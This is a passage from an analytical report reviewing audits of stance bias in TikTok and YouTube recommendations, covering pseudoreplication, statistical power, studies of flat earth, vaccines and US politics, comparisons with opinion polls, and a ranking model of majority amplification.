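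To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers shuffled the stance labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any difference between the "sides" was due to chance. A sound test should give a significant result about 5% of the time. The account-level test did so 4% of the time, while the test on pooled hourly readings did so 95% of the time.

Pseudoreplication is only part of the explanation, though. It makes p smaller but shouldn't change the size of the difference, and for Trump the difference falls from 0.40 among videos to 0.08 among accounts. The likely reason is that some accounts had one relevant video and others had more than a hundred, so a comparison of videos mostly describes the busiest accounts. Comparing accounts is right for testing whether TikTok treats one side's creators worse, but less obviously right for measuring what viewers see, because they see more of the busy accounts.

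### Differences that look like suppression

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to stance. The median pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one. On this topic, larger accounts hardly got more views than smaller ones, so dividing by followers made the larger accounts look suppressed. If two accounts get the same number of views but one has 3.6 times as many followers, the larger account gets only 28% as many views per follower.

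Most of the pro-Palestine accounts' posts were in Arabic, while almost none of the pro-Israel accounts' were. An American audience would watch fewer Arabic videos whatever their stance. The pro-Israel videos had also had more time to collect views. When the researchers first recorded them, the median pro-Israel video was 128 hours old, while the median pro-Palestine video was less than one hour old. The researchers still found no significant difference in reach between accounts when they compared only English videos, or only videos recorded within a day of posting.

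One difference remained at the account level. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, with δ at 0.51 and 0.64 in their favour. Comments hardly differed. The gap for Israel and Palestine was slightly larger among English videos, so language doesn't explain it. Both results narrowly miss significance under the strictest correction for the number of tests, but in 2025 Radway and Edelson also found that pro-Palestine videos got more likes, with 12.6 per hundred views compared with 8.5 for pro-Israel ones.

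Ibrahim and Girmay think a keener audience explains what creators take for a shadow ban better than suppression does. But a system that rewards likes and shares should give more reach to videos that earn more of them, so if these videos had only the same reach as their opponents', something may have held them back. Or TikTok may have shown them mainly to sympathisers, who like more of what they see. Public counts can't separate these possibilities, and the researchers accept that higher engagement doesn't rule out suppression.

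### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

A study of a few dozen accounts can only detect large differences. Ibrahim and Girmay estimate that theirs had a 76–89% chance of detecting a δ of 0.6 and a 63–70% chance of detecting 0.5. The 95% interval for δ on Trump runs from −0.34 to 0.49, which means a pro-Trump account might beat an anti-Trump one in 33% to 75% of pairings. The interval for Israel and Palestine is about as wide.

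The researchers describe this as ruling out "moderate-to-large" effects, which overstates the result. When they analysed individual videos and adjusted for followers and age, their best estimate was that pro-Trump videos got 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones. The interval ran from slightly fewer views to six times as many, and a test better suited to so few accounts gave a p-value of 0.22. The data can't establish whether this gap is real. A shift of a few percentage points, like the one X's ranked feed produced, would be far too small for this design to detect.

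The study is therefore more convincing as a criticism of other research than as evidence that TikTok is neutral. Among other papers, it criticises Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai's *The image war moves to TikTok* (2025), which compared 318 posts from two hashtags as if each were independent, although several could come from one account.

Ibrahim and Girmay also propose a procedure for future audits. Researchers should first identify what they independently sampled, usually accounts, and analyse the data at that level or with a model that allows for the grouping. They should report the design effect and the effective sample size before any pooled test. Before attributing a gap to stance, they should account for followers, video age, language and region. They should register their analysis in advance and publish the results of all reasonable alternative analyses, because 19 of the 24 that Ibrahim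 and Girmay tried were "significant", and not all in the same direction. They should also state how small an effect they could have detected and leave claims about causes to randomised experiments on the platform.

### Separating choice from recommendation on YouTube

To separate users' own choices from YouTube's recommendations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used sock-puppet accounts that copied real people's viewing histories (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). The histories were recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users.

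For each of 125 selected viewing histories, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage. The difference between the first bot and the others shows what the person's own choices added.

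On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

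This supports the sceptics on one important point. A far-right user's feed can be full of far-right videos even when the recommendations make that user's viewing more moderate than it would otherwise be. An auditor who only counts the videos in the feed would blame YouTube for the user's taste. Real users' viewing histories are also more varied than the one-sided ones Haroon and colleagues used to train their profiles.

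But the main experiment included 93 histories dominated by far-right news, 32 centrist ones and none from the far left, so we can't use it to judge whether YouTube has the same moderating effect on both sides. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped the real users' tastes, and the method counts that influence as the users' own preference. And a system that pulls people towards the centre isn't neutral between stances when compared with what they would have chosen themselves.

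### Repeating a TikTok audit

If an audit has measured something stable about a platform, other researchers should be able to repeat it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier studies of what shapes a TikTok feed. One had published incomplete code, and the other's link to its code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video. In some cases, the original bots had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the others. The team needed about nine person-months to rebuild the audit.

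TikTok's feed had also changed, with advertisements now making up about a quarter of the items, and the page's code changed several times during the work. TikTok banned five bots before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up. Baumann and colleagues likewise warn that their audit code may stop working as TikTok updates its platform.

After the experiment, the team requested the bots' personal data from TikTok. The records of watched videos were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. An audit run through the website may therefore be testing the effect of likes that TikTok never took into account.

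Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos influenced the feed most, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less alike, with an average similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in one of the earlier studies. About 36% of videos matched the bots' interests, which was still within the earlier range of 30–50%.

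The choice of measure also affected the results. When the team compared hashtags strictly, feeds in different countries had very little in common. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, the similarity between countries was about 65%, compared with 80–90% within the United States.

These problems don't show that the earlier findings were wrong, since TikTok may have changed in three years. The new findings are also fragile because most conditions ran only once, with one personalised account and one control, so thousands of videos may again amount to very few independent observations. The team did repeat four conditions and got similar results.

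### What this view can't explain away

The sceptics' objections are much weaker against audits in which accounts on both sides follow the same rules and researchers allow for videos being grouped by account. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that the audit of TikTok during the 2024 election, which Ibrahim also led, allowed for this by clustering its errors by account and week. Ye and colleagues' audit of X averaged what each account saw before comparing the groups. Neither result depends on treating thousands of videos as independent, and the accounts followed set rules rather than a user's tastes.

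Those feeds could still have differed because of supply, for example if there were more attack videos from one side. The platform would then not have skewed the feeds deliberately, but users would still see lopsided ones. Supply can't explain the rightward lean in Twitter's randomised experiment.

The absence of a detectable reach gap in April 2026 also does not contradict the election audit. The platform changed owner between the two studies, and they measured different things. Suppose that equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats each see ten political videos. Republicans see nine from their own side and one from the other, while Democrats see eight and two. Democrats then see twice as much opposing content as Republicans do, but total views split only 55 to 45 in favour of Republican videos. A comparison of a few dozen creators' accounts would almost certainly miss that difference.

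## Whether supporters and opponents of a claim are treated alike

If feeds simply return each user's own stance, two people who use the same app in the same way but disagree about a claim should see about the same share of videos they agree with. If feeds favour the dominant stance or one political side, one person should see a larger share than the other. Researchers can test this by giving accounts opposite stances and otherwise identical behaviour.

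Most such tests have been about party politics. In the 2024 TikTok audit, for example, Republican accounts saw more content from their own side. In the KInIT audit described earlier, Pecher and colleagues extended the comparison to disputes about facts. They published the audit in June 2026 at UMAP, a conference on personalised software.

### Sixty-eight accounts, four topics and cooking

The accounts used TikTok's website through American internet addresses and gave ages between 18 and 24. Pecher and colleagues assigned 64 of them to flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics, with equal numbers on each side. Half of these 64 began with an interest in their topic alone, and half with an interest in cooking as well. The other four began with an interest in both sides of US politics.

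The software seeded each account by searching for a phrase that fit its topic and stance, such as "NASA lies flat earth truth" or "debunking flat earth theory". GPT-4.1 checked the first 51 results for videos that matched. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches, trying more phrases if needed to reach 25. Accounts with two interests or two stances watched 25 videos for each. After a day's pause, the account spent about an hour a day on the For You page, where GPT-4.1 judged each video. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matches as before and skipped everything else after a second or two. All accounts except the four with two stances also treated cooking videos as matches.

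The 64 accounts ran for 15 days in September 2025. The two-sided accounts ran for nine days in January 2026, the month TikTok's American app changed owners.

| Topic | "Support" | "Oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | Claims the earth is flat | Debunks or mocks the claim |
| Vaccines | Favours vaccination or debunks myths about it | Calls vaccines dangerous or useless |
| Climate change | Warns about warming or backs climate policy | Denies warming or opposes climate policy |
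| US politics | Trump, Republicans, other right-leaning content | Democrats, liberals, other left-leaning content |

The paper reports that TikTok showed more videos to the support side on both flat earth and vaccines. The support side is flat-earth believers on the first topic and people who trust vaccines on the second.

GPT-4.1's instructions for politics were also odd. They were to label "anything related to Trump" as support, even though the search phrases for the oppose side were criticisms of Trump, such as "Donald Trump controversies". The model evidently didn't follow this literally, given how well it did on the hand-labelled political videos.

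### How much of each topic reached the feeds

When accounts had an interest in both cooking and a contested topic, videos matching those interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were recipes or similar cooking videos. Seeding the contested topic again after three days made almost no difference. Any comparison of stances therefore depends on the 32 accounts that began with a contested topic alone, eight for each topic.

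| Topic | Topic videos, all eight accounts | Per account per day | Uses of the topic's main hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | 31.1 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | 0.6 million |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | 1.2 million |

An appendix to the paper gives lower totals (3,010, 472, 121 and 3) without explaining the difference, but the order is the same.

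The number of videos available on each topic doesn't explain that order. Vaccine hashtags were almost 40 times as common as flat-earth ones, yet the flat-earth accounts saw nearly six times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts saw on theirs. However, the hashtag counts combine both sides of each debate, so they don't show whether more videos were available for one side.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics linked to misinformation. But the study's accounts also helped cooking videos displace their own topics, because they liked every cooking video they were shown, and cooking hashtags had 178 million uses. An account that is rarely shown vaccine videos has few chances to signal interest in them, while each cooking video it likes brings more. The flat-earth accounts got a growing number of flat-earth videos for about five days before cooking videos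 outnumbered them. Political videos stayed at roughly 60–80% of the feed after the first day.

### Flat earth

The four accounts that started with debunking videos saw an average of only eight flat-earth videos each in 15 days, counting those for and against. That leaves about 700 for the four believers' accounts, or roughly 175 each. Most of these took the believers' side, but the believers' accounts also saw more debunking than the debunkers' accounts. The paper reports 53 debunking videos in the believers' feeds, compared with 14 anti-vaccine videos in pro-vaccine feeds.

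The paper doesn't say whether these two numbers are averages per account or totals for four accounts. If they are averages, about 70% of the flat-earth videos in believers' feeds agreed with them. If they are totals, more than 90% did, and the 53 debunking videos come to about 13 per believer, not many more than a debunker saw. A figure caption refers to averages, and the vaccine results suggest the same. If the 14 anti-vaccine videos reported for pro-vaccine accounts were a total, those accounts would have seen about 104 pro-vaccine videos, and it would be surprising that the researchers' test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.14). If 14 is an average, the split was about 62 to 56, which fits that p-value much better.

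The volume differed between the two sides by a ratio of about 20 to 1. That is unlikely to be an accident, even though the paper doesn't report each account separately and a standard rank test with four accounts on each side can't give a p-value below 0.03. Eight videos per debunker are too few to tell whether the two sides saw the same share of agreement.

Moderation is a poor explanation for the difference, because it should have favoured the debunkers. The rules TikTok released in April 2024 make conspiracy theories that may cause moderate harm ineligible for the For You feed, but allow videos that debunk them. Moderators do sometimes remove content that counters misinformation. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok removed a video in which one of the British charity's fact-checkers gave advice on spotting false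 claims about conflict in the Middle East. But one case can't account for a gap this large.

A likelier explanation is that TikTok misidentified the debunkers' interests. Their search phrases included "physics that destroys flat earth claims", "pilot explains earth curvature" and "funniest flat earth TikToks". An account that likes the results could easily look like it belongs to a fan of physics, aviation or comedy, and GPT-4.1 would have classed videos on those subjects as unrelated. Flat-earth belief has its own creators and vocabulary, but few people who think the earth is round want to hear about it every day. If this is right, the system treated the two sides differently because they resembled different kinds of viewer, and a real opponent of the flat-earth claim might have no complaint about the feed.

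### Vaccines

The vaccine accounts saw so few relevant videos that a comparison is hardly possible. Over 15 days, accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos saw about two each, and accounts seeded with pro-vaccine videos saw about 30 each.

Here moderation could explain part of the gap. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* rules forbid misleading statements about vaccines, so an anti-vaccine account should see few videos that agree with it, however the ranking works. In a filing to California on the second half of 2025, TikTok confirmed that its guidelines also covered search and eligibility for the For You feed. But moderation can't explain why these accounts also saw hardly any pro-vaccine videos. Some of their search phrases, such as "home remedies over shots" and "5g and vaccine connection?", also covered other topics, so the system may again have inferred a different interest.

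Labelling errors matter more for rare topics. In tests, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether a video was about vaccines 95% of the time, and its mistakes were false positives. According to the paper's appendix, the vaccine accounts saw about 10,000 videos, and the model labelled 121 of them as about vaccines. The error rate in these feeds must have been far below 5%, or the model would have labelled several hundred. But even a rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false positives, and the two videos per anti-vaccine account could all be mistakes.

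### US politics

Politics was the only topic with enough videos for the audit to compare the two sides properly. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw mostly videos from their own side and occasional ones from the other. The number of videos matching an account's leaning did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.939).

That doesn't show that the sides were equal, and a rule of thumb gives an idea of how much the audit could have missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

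accounts per side = 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

The standard deviation here is how much the share of agreeing videos varies among accounts that behave identically. In Baumann and colleagues' audit, gaming made up 53% to 92% of the gaming accounts' feeds, so 15 percentage points is a reasonable guess. With four accounts per side, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would be 30 points, or slightly more because the rule underestimates this gap for very small samples. The 2024 audit reported a gap of about 12 points in favour of Republican accounts, and one that size in September 2025 would probably have gone undetected.

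Counting videos is also a crude measure when viewing time is fixed. An account that watches matching videos to the end sees fewer videos in an hour than one that keeps skipping, so two accounts could receive the same number of matching videos, but these could make up different shares of the videos each one saw. The counts also spiked at the same times for both sides, with each side's accounts together seeing 400–500 political videos in some half-hour periods. Whatever caused the spikes affected all the accounts at once, which is another reason not to treat each half-hour as independent evidence.

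The audit's most striking result came from the four accounts with an interest in both sides. The left-leaning share of their political videos rose from 85% to 90%, and the rest were right-leaning, so their stance balance moved from about −0.7 to about −0.8. Pecher and colleagues describe this as a drift towards the oppose side, which in the seeding meant criticism of Trump. But the drift was only five points in nine days, and the lean that was present from the start is a much larger finding.

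The p-value for this preference was 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to have come from four independent accounts. If all four lean the same way, a sign test gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Even if the researchers had pooled the accounts and treated the 18 half-hour periods as independent, the smallest p-value their test could give is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They must have counted smaller units, such as each account's half-hours separately, which is pseudoreplication. Those half-hours aren't independent, because a feed with two interests can tip towards one of them, as some of Baumann and colleagues' did, and a feed that tips early will produce dozens of lopsided half-hours from a single event.

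Even if the lean is real, a baseline is needed to tell whether the algorithm favoured one side. The study had no unseeded political accounts for comparison and didn't count how many videos each side was uploading in January 2026. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that the news at the time may have made anti-Trump videos more common and more popular. If 85% of new political videos criticised him, the feeds matched the supply and favoured neither side. The instruction to label anything about Trump as "support" can't explain the anti-Trump lean, because it would have made the feeds look more right-wing than they were. The lack of a neutral category could explain it, if the model classified ordinary news reports about a controversial president as anti-Trump.

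This lean is the opposite of the one the 2024 audit found, but both went against the party that held the White House at the time.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories on YouTube

Several years earlier, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) compared believers with debunkers on YouTube in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*. They used more than 150 accounts to study five subjects: the 9/11 attacks, "chemtrails" (the idea that aircraft spray harmful chemicals), flat earth, the moon landings and vaccines. For each subject, ten accounts watched 20 videos promoting the conspiracy theory, ten watched 20 debunking it and ten watched 20 neutral ones. For vaccines, "promoting" meant anti-vaccine, the reverse of the labelling in the TikTok audit.

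In a shorter report on the same audit, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, Juneja and Mitra (2020) found that YouTube recommended more debunking videos to accounts with an anti-vaccine history than to accounts that had watched debunking videos, the opposite of a filter bubble. They attribute this to YouTube's efforts to reduce anti-vaccine recommendations. In search, though, the anti-vaccine accounts got more anti-vaccine results than the others.

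They also write that every subject except vaccines showed a filter bubble in recommendations, but their table doesn't support this for flat earth. Accounts that had watched flat-earth videos were recommended more of them in the "up next" position than accounts that had watched debunking videos, but fewer in the five recommendations below it. The tests treated about 3,000 recommendations from 30 accounts as independent, so some of these differences may be noise.

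Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated much of this in March 2021 with ten runs per subject. Each bot watched 40 promoting videos and then 40 debunking ones, each for up to half an hour. The researchers labelled the top ten recommendations beside the video as promoting (+1), neutral (0) or debunking (−1) and averaged the scores. Neutral videos pull this average towards zero, so it isn't the same as the balance between promoting and debunking videos.

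| Subject | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landings | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

On flat earth and vaccines, the debunking videos changed the recommendations about three times as much as the promoting videos had. The share of debunking recommendations rose from 16% to 48% for flat earth and from 9% to 37% for vaccines. On 9/11, the promoting and debunking videos had effects of similar size in opposite directions. After 40 videos claiming that the moon landings were faked, the recommendations contained more debunking than before, though the change could be due to chance.

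These results don't establish that YouTube responded more readily to debunkers, which would be the reverse of the flat-earth result on TikTok, because no bot started with debunking videos. By the end of the debunking phase, a bot had watched 80 videos on its subject, so YouTube had twice as much evidence of the bot's interest as it had before that phase. Much of the change also came immediately after the first debunking video, probably because recommendations beside a video depend heavily on that video.

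Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, also analysed the same bots' YouTube homepages, which aren't tied to a particular video. After the anti-vaccine phase, anti-vaccine videos had risen from 4% to 10% of the top homepage recommendations, and debunking videos from 25% to 36%. On the flat-earth homepages, promoting videos rose from 2% to 10% and debunking ones from 12% to 16%. Neither shift in the overall score was statistically significant. Still, the pattern resembles the results for the believers' accounts on TikTok, where an interest in flat earth brought more videos from both sides. A system that recognises a video's subject more reliably than its stance would produce this pattern on either platform.

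These figures rely partly on a machine-learning model that misclassified 17% of promoting videos as debunking and 9% of debunking videos as promoting. These errors would make a believer's bubble look weaker than it was, but promoting videos were too rare for them to explain most of the rise in debunking.

The YouTube studies also show that results can go out of date quickly. After a history of watching anti-vaccine videos, 77% of "up next" videos were debunking in 2019, but only 19% were in 2021. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that most of the changes since 2019 came from new content on YouTube, which for vaccines may have meant videos about COVID-19. But Srba and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't reliably separate changes in content from changes in the software. YouTube was also removing promoting videos much faster than debunking ones. Srba and colleagues report that about a year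 after the audit, 14% of the promoting videos were gone, compared with 1% of the debunking ones. Removals this uneven would leave believers with fewer recommended videos they agree with, even if the ranking rules were the same for both sides.

In search results, by contrast, Tomlein and colleagues found no filter bubble, even after 40 conspiracy videos. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of YouTube videos about election fraud, found that searches returned more videos opposing claims of fraud than supporting them. If a believer and a sceptic get the same list of debunking videos, the software treats them equally, but the sceptic agrees with far more of the videos.

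### Subjects that disappear for both sides

The climate accounts on TikTok saw six videos about climate change in total, too few to show whether the platform treated the two sides alike. TikTok forbids climate change denial, and Pecher and colleagues found that its search often refused to show results for climate phrases. The blocked searches could have made accounts on both sides harder to seed, but every account found 25 suitable videos. The accounts that favoured climate action then saw almost nothing on the subject, although their videos broke no rule.

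Recommendations on YouTube Shorts also drift away from political subjects. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started from 2,124 short videos about the territorial disputes in the South China Sea, 281 about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and 2,137 on general subjects. They opened each one in a fresh browser and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations, watching each for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. Across the three viewing times, they collected 685,842 videos, which GPT-4o classified by relevance, topic and emotional tone.

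Relevance to the original subject fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, however long the bots watched. Recommendations shifted to entertainment, cheerful videos became more common and angry ones rarer, and the recommended videos had many more views and likes than the starting ones. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, found a similar drift when they compared still images from the videos and captions generated for them.

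Cakmak and colleagues interpret this as a bias against politically sensitive content. However, their bots had no account or history, and in each version they watched every video for the same length of time. Their behaviour showed no more interest in Taiwan than in the comedy clip that followed, so a system that defaults to popular videos when it has little data about a user would behave the same way. The researchers also didn't measure stance. The study shows that one video about a dispute isn't enough to keep the dispute in a feed, but it doesn't show whether a committed supporter and a committed opponent would have been treated differently.

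### An audit that would settle the question

The TikTok results leave each topic in a different position:

| Topic | Did the two sides' feeds differ? | What prevents a firmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | Yes, in the number of topic videos; unknown for the share that agreed | Debunkers saw about eight topic videos each |
| Vaccines | Untestable | Too few videos, and one side often breaks TikTok's rules |
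| Climate change | Untestable | Six videos in total |
| US politics, one-sided accounts | No difference found | Four accounts per side could miss a 30-point gap |
| US politics, two-sided accounts | Feeds leaned left | Four accounts and no baseline |

Academic researchers could fill some of the gaps without running new accounts. They can apply for access to *Dataset for paper "Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok"* (2026), whose record lists an account identifier, a description and a transcript for the videos. They could then calculate a separate balance for each of the four two-sided accounts and check whether the "unrelated" videos in the debunkers' feeds were mostly about physics and aeroplanes.

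A new audit should choose subjects on which neither side breaks the platform's rules, such as gun control or abortion, so that the effects of ranking can be separated from those of moderation. It should also replace search with a fixed list of starting videos, matched across the two sides for length, popularity and how directly they address the subject. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer misinformation in TikTok's search, argues that the wording of a query affects the results, and two sides of a debate rarely use the same words.

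Kaplan and colleagues' cloning method would solve the problem of misread interests. An account would first watch equal numbers of videos from both sides until the subject appeared regularly in its feed. The researchers would then make four copies of the account. One would watch only supporting videos, one only opposing videos, one everything on the subject, and one nothing on the subject. Because all four would share the same history, later differences would come from their behaviour after the split and from chance. The copy that watches everything would be the baseline, because it shows what the system offers someone who is interested but hasn't taken a side. The method also works in TikTok's mobile app, which avoids Mosnar and colleagues' doubt about whether likes made through the website count.

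The comparison with this baseline should use odds, because percentage points are misleading when one side starts near the top of the scale. In the invented example about closing city centres to cars, personalisation raised the share of agreeing videos by 16 points for supporters (from 74% to 90%) and by 24 for opponents (from 26% to 50%). The odds, however, rose by a factor of 3.2 for supporters and 2.8 for opponents, so the system had adapted to the two sides about equally.

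Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 36 independently seeded accounts per side by the rule of thumb above, and a five-point gap about 144. The researchers should analyse one figure per account, and report the number of topic videos each side saw separately from the share that agreed with that side. People should check the labels on a sample of videos from the feeds, using a category for neutral and mixed videos and reporting error rates separately for each side. Regularly sampling new uploads would measure how many videos each side posts, and checking them repeatedly would show which side's videos were disappearing. A video that appears in search but never in any feed may have been ruled ineligible for recommendation.

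The audit would need at least two subjects, one dominated by the left on that platform and one by the right. If personalisation raises the odds of users seeing their own stance by the same factor for both sides on both subjects, the system learns every stance equally well, and any remaining gap between the feeds was already in the baseline. If the odds rise more for whichever side dominates the subject, personalisation is magnifying the dominant stance. A larger rise for the same political side on both subjects would point to a political lean.

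## Whether the favoured stance matches majority opinion, and what produces the match

An opinion poll can show whether most people hold the stance a feed favours only if it covers the same months as the audit and roughly the same question as the videos. It should also represent the platform's users, who in TikTok's case are younger than the general public.

Abortion and the war in Gaza come closest to meeting these conditions. On abortion, Pew Research Center surveyed 6,174 American adults days after the Supreme Court overturned Roe (*Majority of Public Disapproves of Supreme Court's Decision To Overturn Roe*, 2022). On the war, it surveyed 12,693 adults in February 2024 (*Younger Americans stand out in their views of the Israel-Hamas war*). Matsumoto and colleagues based their estimates of TikTok users' opinions on these two surveys. For the other topics, the comparison has to rely on election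 results or the general direction of opinion.

### Six topics against the polls

| Topic and period | What the audit found more of | Opinion at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 2022 | Pro-choice videos (96.5%) | Pro-choice: 65.5% of TikTok users, 70% of under-30s | Match |
| Israel/Palestine, 2023–24 | Pro-Palestine videos (88.2%) | Pro-Palestine: 46.3% of TikTok users, 70% of under-30s | Slight mismatch for all users, match for under-30s |
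| US election, 2024 | Videos favouring Republicans (60–64%) | Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points but lost among under-30s | Weak match nationally, mismatch for under-30s |
| Trump, January 2026 | Left-leaning videos (85–90%) | More Americans disapproved of Trump than approved | Probable match, but too thin to judge |
| Vaccines, September 2025 | Vaccine videos in pro-vaccine feeds | Most Americans favour vaccination | Too thin to judge |
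| Flat earth, September 2025 | Flat-earth videos in believers' feeds | Very few Americans think the earth is flat | Mismatch in volume, too thin to judge on stance |

The war figures exclude people and videos that took neither side. If we included the many Americans who sympathised with both peoples or with neither, no stance would have a majority, even among young people.

The election percentages are this report's calculations from the feeds that Ibrahim and colleagues recorded. If Democratic and Republican accounts were equally numerous and saw equal numbers of political videos, 60% of the partisan videos in New York would be on the Republican side, as would 62% in Georgia and 64% in Texas. These shares are all larger than Trump's share of the national vote. But the accounts' stated ages were 22 to 24, and voters of that age preferred Kamala Harris.

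The last three rows come from the audit by Pecher and colleagues, and all three are weak evidence. The January 2026 result comes from only four accounts, and the audit sorted videos into left and right, which isn't the same as approving or disapproving of Trump. On vaccines and flat earth, one side's accounts received almost no relevant videos. The researchers suggest that the favoured stances may have been more common and popular on TikTok. If so, flat earth shows how much the majority stance among videos can differ from the majority opinion among users.

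Only abortion and Israel/Palestine have comparable percentages for both users and videos, and two topics are too few to show whether feeds lean further towards a stance when more people hold it. Their correlation is +1, but this is uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line. Even with six topics, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. Researchers would need about 29 topics to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and they would need to choose those topics without knowing how lopsided the videos were.

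### How much a feed would have to exaggerate

A simple rule puts the size of a mismatch on one scale. The odds of a stance are the share that supports it divided by the share that opposes it, and the rule is

feed odds = (user odds)^k

The feed matches its users' opinions if k is 1, exaggerates the majority's share if k is above 1, and is more evenly split than its users if k is between 0 and 1. Either side can be labelled support, because swapping the labels inverts both odds and leaves k unchanged. The rule and the results below are this report's own calculations, and k measures the size of the gap between the feed and opinion but doesn't explain it.

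For abortion, the user odds are 65.5/34.5 = 1.9 and the odds among videos are 96.5/3.5 = 27.6. Getting from the first to the second requires a k of ln(27.6)/ln(1.9), or about 5.2. Sampling error in the videos alone gives a range of 4.4 to 6.0, but the estimate of user opinion affects k more. In March 2022, before the draft ruling leaked, Pew Research Center found that adults under 30 favoured legal abortion by 74% to 25%. If TikTok's users had held the same views, k would be only 3.1.

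If feeds followed opinion in each state with a k of 5.2, they would differ greatly between states. In the states where abortion remained legal through at least 24 weeks, 65% of adults disapproved of the Court's ruling and 34% approved. In the states with new or upcoming bans, 52% disapproved and 46% approved. If disapproval is a rough measure of pro-choice opinion, the rule predicts feeds that are 97% pro-choice in the first group of states and 65% pro-choice in the second. Even a small audit with accounts in both groups of states would detect that difference.

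For Israel and Palestine, no positive k works. The odds that a user with a stance was pro-Palestine were 46.3/53.7 = 0.86, and the odds among videos were 7.5, but any positive power of a number below 1 is also below 1. Solving for k gives −13.6. If the survey were off by about seven points, enough to reverse the two sides' shares, k would be +13.6, so the rule is useless when opinion is this close to even. Among adults under 30, who sided with the Palestinians by 33% to 14%, the odds were 2.4 and k is about 2.3. Whether TikTok exaggerated a majority or promoted a minority therefore depends on whose opinion we count.

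### How ranking could enlarge a majority

Ranking can turn a majority of users into a larger majority of views if one group's reactions affect what another group sees. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model in which the size of this influence can be varied. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing users arrive one at a time and each clicks on one item in a ranked list of news. They prefer items from their own side and items near the top. Each click makes the item more popular, and more popular items move up:

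popularity gain = (1 + η × h) × w

Here h is 1 if the user also likes or shares the item and 0 otherwise, and η is the extra reward for a like or share. The weight w is 1 in the ranking shown to the user's own group and 1 − λ in the rankings shown to other groups. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same list, and when λ is 1, each group's list depends only on its own members.

If 65 pro-choice and 35 pro-life users each click once and λ is 0.5, the pro-life ranking receives 35 points from pro-life users and 32.5 from pro-choice users. Pro-choice users therefore supply 48% of the points in the pro-life ranking, while pro-life users supply only 21% of those in the pro-choice ranking. The same rule applies to both groups, but the smaller one gets a list shaped much more by people it disagrees with. Users also prefer items near the top, which reinforces any lead. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated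 that each step up the list made a click 1.09 times as likely, so the top item of ten would get about 2.2 times as many clicks as the bottom one if they were otherwise equally attractive.

When the researchers tested the ranking on people, however, the biggest gain went to centrist news, which neither side strongly objected to, rather than to the larger side's news. They first measured how 432 Americans responded to randomly ordered lists on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Another 1,534 then used lists that changed with every visitor's choice. On the lists that were the same for everybody and counted only clicks, centrist news rose to an average position of 2.4, although the participants' views clustered towards the extremes. Left-wing items came next, at 4.7 for moderate ones and 6.0 for extreme ones, ahead of right-wing items at 6.7 and 7.7. The participants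 leaned slightly left, so the order of left and right fits a majority effect.

The other lists were fully personalised and gave a click followed by a like or share 101 times the weight of a click alone. Among both left- and right-leaning users, these lists drew about 20% more clicks on extreme items from the user's own side than the shared lists did, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news. The model had predicted this, because people with extreme views like and share more. On abortion, the same process would fill pro-life users' feeds with uncompromising pro-life videos, which is not what most of them remembered seeing on TikTok.

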